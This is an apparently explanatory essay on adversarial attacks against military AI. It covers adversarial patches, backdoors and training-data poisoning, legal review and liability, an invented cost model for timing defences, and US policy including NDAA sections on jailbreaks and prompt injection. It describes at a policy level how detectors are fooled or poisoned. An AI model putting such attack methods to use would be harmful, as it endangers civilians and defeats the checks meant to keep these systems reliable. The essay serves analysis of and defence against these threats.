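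A reviewer can limit the damage from a failure without knowing what would trigger it. For example, forbidding the weapon's use on roads with civilian traffic protects that traffic whether the failure comes from a backdoor, a painted insignia or an ordinary mistake. Spazian and colleagues judge that limited autonomy could be lawful for certain tasks under certain conditions, but that a system carrying out every step of a mission on its own is in all likelihood neither feasible nor lawful.

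Despite the duty to foresee interference, reviewers still need to know how likely it is. A human gunner can also mistake a disguised bus for a troop carrier, and hardly any weapon would pass review if the mere possibility of deception were enough to fail it. Reviewers have to decide which deceptions are realistic, and for that they need the sort of field evidence that RAND began to collect.

Scott-Hayward proposes a more definite requirement, that no one accept an AI-based security system without evidence that somebody has tested its resistance to attack. She also wants buyers to ask first whether AI suits the job. She points to RobustBench, which scores image classifiers against a standard set of strong attacks, as a model for other fields. Such a score would show that the army had tested for weaknesses, which bears on responsibility. It would be less useful for predicting how the system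 would handle the next attack, and she acknowledges that tests built from known attacks don't account for unexpected ones.

Retraining can also outpace legal review. RAND's researchers expected an army to retrain its model within days or weeks of discovering an attack. But a retrained model may behave differently from the one the lawyers approved, and Spazian and colleagues say that reviews of systems that keep learning may need regular revision. If a new review takes three months and retraining takes one week, the army must either keep using a model with a flaw the enemy knows about or send out one that no lawyer has examined. By 2018, states in the expert group had already asked whether a self-learning weapon would need a new review every time it changed itself.

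### When the deceiver is responsible

An enemy who fools a weapon may be at fault, as well as the army that owns it. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack* proposes a test based on foreseeable harm. If the person who made the deceptive pattern could foresee the harm it would cause, legal responsibility for the resulting attack may pass from the weapon's user to that person.

Puscas notes that customary law permits ruses of war as long as they break no other rule, but that tampering with a dataset so that a drone attacks civilian buses would violate the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Painting a truck so that a drone overlooks it is much like covering it with a camouflage net. If a crew instead makes a pattern that causes the drone to target a nearby bus, the harm is plainly foreseeable, and the crew would be responsible under the foreseeability test.

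The hard cases fall in between, as when the crew only wants to hide but its pattern makes the drone's missile lock on to the next vehicle in the road. Whether the crew should have foreseen this depends on how well it understood the enemy's detector. A white-box attacker can run the model and see what the pattern does, so he is more likely both to succeed and to be responsible for what follows. A blind attacker is largely guessing, which gives him a better excuse, but he still used a pattern without knowing where it would send the missile.

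## Why analysts disagree about how soon to act

An army with a legal duty to foresee interference must still decide whether to pay for a defence this year or ten years from now. That decision depends on how likely a working attack is in the near future, how much harm it would do, how long a defence takes to build, and what a late start would cost. Analysts have argued mostly about likelihood and harm, but even when they agree on both, the time and cost of a defence can decide the matter.

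### Two analysts who agree about the enemy

In this invented example, Mara and Tom both think there is a 10 percent chance that an enemy will start using a working attack on the army's drones in the next ten years. They agree that the attack would cost the army $10 million a month in lost equipment until it had a defence, and that the defence would cost $20 million. Mara thinks engineers could build the defence in two weeks by retraining the detector, while Tom thinks they would need three years.

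Let $C$ be the cost of the defence, $p$ the chance that the attack comes, $e$ the chance that a defence built early would stop it, $H$ the monthly harm, $T$ the months needed to build the defence, and $R$ any extra cost of starting late. If the army finishes an early defence before the attack comes, starting now is cheaper than waiting when

$$C < p\,e\,(C + HT + R)$$

The right-hand side is what the army can expect to save by starting now. In millions of dollars:

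| Invented case | $T$ | $R$ | $e$ | Expected saving | Cheaper choice at $C = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Two weeks | 0 | 100% | 2.5 | Wait |
| Tom | Three years | 0 | 100% | 38 | Start now |
| Mara, with a costly late start | Two weeks | 200 | 100% | 22.5 | Start now |
| Tom, with an unreliable defence | Three years | 0 | 50% | 19 | Wait, narrowly |

Mara's two weeks match RAND's estimate that retraining takes days to weeks, while Tom's three years are closer to the four years DARPA gave its GARD programme. Both can be right, because Mara is estimating how long it takes to fix a known pattern and Tom how long it takes to find protection against whole classes of attack.

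The third row could describe records of where training photographs came from. An army can keep these records cheaply while collecting the photographs but can't recreate them later. If it discovers poisoning and has no records, it may have to replace the whole dataset. The last row reflects past defences that failed against attacks their designers hadn't expected. Doubts about the available defences are therefore a reason to delay buying one, even for someone who takes the threat seriously.

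### The commission that wanted to act at once

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made the official American case for acting at once in its final report of March 2021. Congress set up the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* lists adversarial AI among five threats that "already have been, or soon will be" used against the United States. The commission called the threat "not hypothetical" because attacks were already affecting commercial systems.

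NSCAI's evidence was also commercial. To support its claim that attacks were happening, it cited a 2020 Microsoft blog post. It also cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine learning, and an estimate that less than 1 percent of spending on AI research went to security. The survey and the estimate show how little organisations had prepared but not how likely an attack is, and low spending might be reasonable if the risk is low. To apply this evidence to the military, NSCAI relied on the general argument that AI will be open to attack wherever people use it, "civilian or military".

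Ram Shankar Siva Kumar co-wrote both the Microsoft post and the survey. Two years later, he and Anderson quoted the commission's "not hypothetical" line as a warning in *AI Security*, an article built around their 2023 book on attacks against machine learning. Much of the evidence came from one researcher, though someone who reads the commission's report and then the article may take them for two independent judgments.

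A footnote in the commission's chapter says threats can be graded by "seriousness, likelihood, imminence, and tractability", which is close to the four parts of urgency, but the chapter doesn't grade adversarial AI this way. The phrase "already have been, or soon will be" covers all five threats together, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone had yet attacked a military AI system.

NSCAI's recommendations are more careful than the warning. It wanted every agency to work out how enemies could attack its key AI systems. It also wanted dedicated red teams, possibly shared across government because so few people had the skills. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* also recommends more research on security and robustness, and designs that limit the damage from a failure. Each AI component would check its input before using it and its output before passing it on.

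Most of these measures would also help against ordinary faults. The commission wanted reliable AI systems because otherwise "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them". DARPA also wanted the armed forces to use more AI, but it thought exaggerated fears might put them off.

Siva Kumar and Anderson argue for urgency by comparing AI with the rest of computer security. They cite David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, who considers an operating system's protection acceptable only if an attack has less than a one in 400 million chance of success. They write that roughly half of attacks succeed against models built with the best techniques for robustness. That rate shows how weak the models are, but it can't be used as $p$ because it leaves out whether an enemy would try the attack and could deliver it. Their article also shows a patterned sweater that hides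 its wearer from detectors in a controlled setting but generally fails in real ones.

### The Air Force's missing office

In September 2021 Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, who oversaw intelligence and cyber operations for the US Air Force, told a conference that people assumed a finished AI system carried no risk. She recalled that Rena DeHenre, an intelligence officer back from a fellowship at MIT, had asked which organisation she could join to defend the service's algorithms. O'Brien told her that such an organisation "doesn't exist in the Air Force. You're it!", according to Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force's Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*.

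O'Brien's story is good evidence that the Air Force had no office to defend its AI, though it is only one general's account. It isn't evidence of an attack, and she didn't claim it was. She said that deployed AI was still in its infancy and that the Air Force should prepare for enemies who might corrupt its training data. The National Academies later found that the service had few AI systems, so in 2021 such an office would have had little to defend.

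How much the gap mattered depended on how quickly the Air Force could fill it. DeHenre had just published an article calling for a military red team to attack the Pentagon's own AI. She wanted to staff it with service members instead of contractors, though she accepted that they would lack some technical skill at first. She imagined a selection process like the one for the Air Force Weapons School, which trains the service's best instructors.

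A small team that can study these attacks probably takes years to build, much longer than retraining a detector. This seems a better argument for starting early than most of the warnings, because it holds even if patches don't work. Such a team costs little and can study whichever attack turns out to matter, whereas an early technical defence may protect against the wrong one.

*Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) describes a working group on adversarial AI for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The group's first topics were robustness as a part of trustworthy AI, the security of the whole process of building and using a model, and the weaknesses of different kinds of model. It existed to share research and avoid duplicated work, so it wasn't the sort of office DeHenre was looking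 for.

Shipp and colleagues warn that attacks could cause "catastrophic failures" in missions that depend on AI, but they write that the link between a successful demonstration and real-world risk "requires quantification". The official view had hardly changed five years later, in 2025, when Nathaniel Bastian, a co-author who now manages SABER, called the operational risk unknown.

The 2020 paper also explains why the number is hard to get. A small change in how engineers train a model can stop a published poisoning attack from working, and some kinds of object are easier to attack than others, so a single successful example proves little. To get the number, researchers would need to choose their targets at random and hold every attack to the same limits, such as the same share of poisoned data.

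Even a reliable success rate might be the wrong measure. For cyber defence, Shipp and colleagues ask when a percentage is the best guide and when a single rare catastrophe matters more. If an attack works once in a thousand attempts, an analyst responsible for supply trucks may reasonably ignore it, while one responsible for missile warning may not, even though they agree on the figure.

### Ordinary precautions and ordinary failures

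The case for ordinary precautions is that they are useful even if nobody attacks the AI. Access controls on training data also stop spies, and field tests also find honest mistakes. RAND recommended such measures, along with watching the research literature and saving specialised spending for attacks shown to work. The National Academies likewise put cyber defence first.

Both parts of this approach have gaps. Cyber defences can't stop an enemy from painting a truck, and watching the literature reveals only published attacks. An army that follows the advice accepts some risk from a secret physical attack so it can spend its money on protection it will certainly use.

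There is a strong case for spending money on preventing accidental failures instead of countering adversarial attacks. Siva Kumar and Anderson recount that the US Air Force trained an experimental system to detect surface-to-surface missiles. It seemed to be 90 percent accurate, but in field tests it was only about 25 percent accurate. Its training examples had shown missiles only at an oblique angle, so it failed on vertical ones.

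The drop was very large even though no enemy had interfered. An attack that cut a working detector's accuracy from 90 percent to zero whenever it succeeded would have to succeed in 72 percent of encounters to bring the average down to 25 percent. Nothing in RAND's desert trials or the Johns Hopkins results suggests that a patch could succeed that often in the field.

However, the Air Force found the missile problem by testing and never deployed the system. Similar tests might well miss a backdoor. Funding should go first to preventing accidents, because they are common and tests can expose them, but those reasons don't justify spending all of it there.

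Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues more broadly that the US Defense Department lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be in combat. Kuntz imagines a network of sensors and weapons covering a whole theatre of war, which would identify hundreds or thousands of targets and assign weapons to them, sometimes without waiting for a person. No commander could responsibly authorise such a network without a reliable prediction of its errors.

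Kuntz wants the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly while developing ways to predict its errors. She considers this urgent because China's missiles and aircraft increasingly threaten American forces abroad, and she thinks AI could help restore the balance. She proposes that selected commanders use their own funds to experiment for two to four years, while they and the Pentagon's AI office develop competing sets of tools. These tools would also help testers judge attacks, since testers can't measure the damage from an attack unless they know how the system performs without one.

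Defending against conventional deception competes for the same money. RAND expects enemies to prefer cheaper tricks, which suggests that an army should first test whether nets, decoys and unusual paint fool its detectors. These tests would be cheap and would reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit without any expertise. RAND left such tests of camera-based detectors to future work.

### What changes an analyst's mind

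One way to see where the disagreements come from is to look at cases where the same people or organisation reached different judgments.

| Who judged | What changed | The judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins team, 2021 | The attack | Patches were not yet likely to work in war, but backdoors were a credible threat |
| RAND team, 2022 | The system under attack | Hiding from cameras looked mostly infeasible, but attacks on speech systems "could be approaching operational relevance" |
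| TrojAI researchers, 2026 | The kind of model | Detection methods worked on smaller models, but language models "represent a security crisis" |
| Lohn, 2020 and 2022 | The question, and the evidence | Defenders "appear to be losing", but many attacks were infeasible in the field |
| DARPA, 2019 and 2025 | The question | The military needed better defences, then needed to know how large the risk was |

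The first three rows are the most informative because each compares judgments from one team at one time, so the differences come from the attack and the system rather than the organisation's purpose. Many apparent disagreements about urgency would probably shrink if analysts first named the same attack on the same system.

The last two rows are harder to interpret because both the date and the question changed. Lohn's primer for policymakers explained a weakness in the models, while the RAND team tested whether an enemy could exploit it, so Lohn could hold both views without contradiction. DARPA's two positions are compatible for the same reason.

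An organisation's purpose affects which questions it asks. Congress told the NSCAI to consider how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security, so the commission naturally produced a plan for the whole government. RAND's client asked about feasibility, so that is what RAND assessed. This doesn't show that either body distorted its evidence to suit its purpose.

Evidence about likelihood explains little of the disagreement, because there is so little of it. No public assessment gives a measured probability of attack for any fielded military system, so analysts rely on comparisons, and their choice of comparison largely determines how likely they think an attack is. An attack on military AI looks likely when compared with commercial cyberattacks, but remote when judged by adversarial patches that failed in a desert.

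### What Congress has ordered

American lawmakers acted without waiting for that number. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy, took effect on 18 December 2025 and contains two sections on AI security.

In Section 1512 of the *FY2026 NDAA* (2025), the U.S. Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to put in place a cybersecurity policy for all its AI. The policy must cover model theft, tampering, attacks through suppliers and model files that run hidden code. It must also cover two dangers specific to models that follow instructions: jailbreaks, which get round a model's restrictions, and prompt injection, which slips an attacker's instructions into what the model reads. The section doesn't mention adversarial patches or other physical tricks, so lawmakers were evidently thinking more about software and language models than about physical attacks.

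The same section requires a review of the Pentagon's AI security, including the risks from authorised and unauthorised software and the gaps in protection. Congress wanted the precautions in the policy by 16 June 2026, about eleven weeks before the report on the review was due on 31 August. The report goes to the two armed services committees, and the section doesn't require anyone to publish it.

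U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) calls for a security framework for companies that develop or host AI for the Pentagon, covering poisoned data, insiders, theft and tampering by adversaries. The protection must be proportional to the risk from theft or tampering, and the Pentagon must weigh its benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Priority goes to the most capable systems, which may interest attackers most. A small detector on a drone could be a low priority, even if an army relies on it heavily.

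Both sections are precautionary. They name kinds of attack but cite no incidents or estimates of likelihood. Statutes seldom cite such evidence, so lawmakers may still have had some. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also makes a precautionary argument when it says that section 1513 closes "a dangerous gap".

Commentators disagree about how the Pentagon will strike the balance that section 1513 requires. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast the section with a January 2026 memo in which Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They expect the Pentagon to favour speed, and they want Congress to check that it takes adversarial tampering seriously. Commentary in *Lawfare* finds more agreement between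 the two, because Hegseth also defined responsible AI partly as AI that the department employs "securely". Hegseth and the commission both warned against starting late, but he was concerned about AI arriving too late, while the commission was concerned about the government failing to protect its systems.

Neither section requires a red team, which both the NSCAI and DeHenre wanted in 2021. Another section of the act, 1533, requires a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the method isn't due until June 2027, and the assessments of major systems not until January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a specialised targeting model with a few dozen users might be exempt.

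Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a firmer rule, also as a precaution, in June 2026. Under her bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a senior official would have to approve any AI that supports lethal targeting before the armed forces deploy it. Approval would depend on realistic tests, "including adversarial conditions where feasible". This would come closer than the 2025 law to requiring the kind of evidence RAND and DARPA have looked for, but "where feasible" would give officials wide discretion over whether to test under those conditions.

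In July 2026, the House of Representatives passed a version of the next defence authorisation act that might eventually help analysts estimate how likely attacks are. It would create a programme to record and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Counts of real attempts would be much better evidence of likelihood than a survey of companies, although they would miss any attack that nobody noticed. A motion to begin debating the Senate's version had failed eight days before the House vote.
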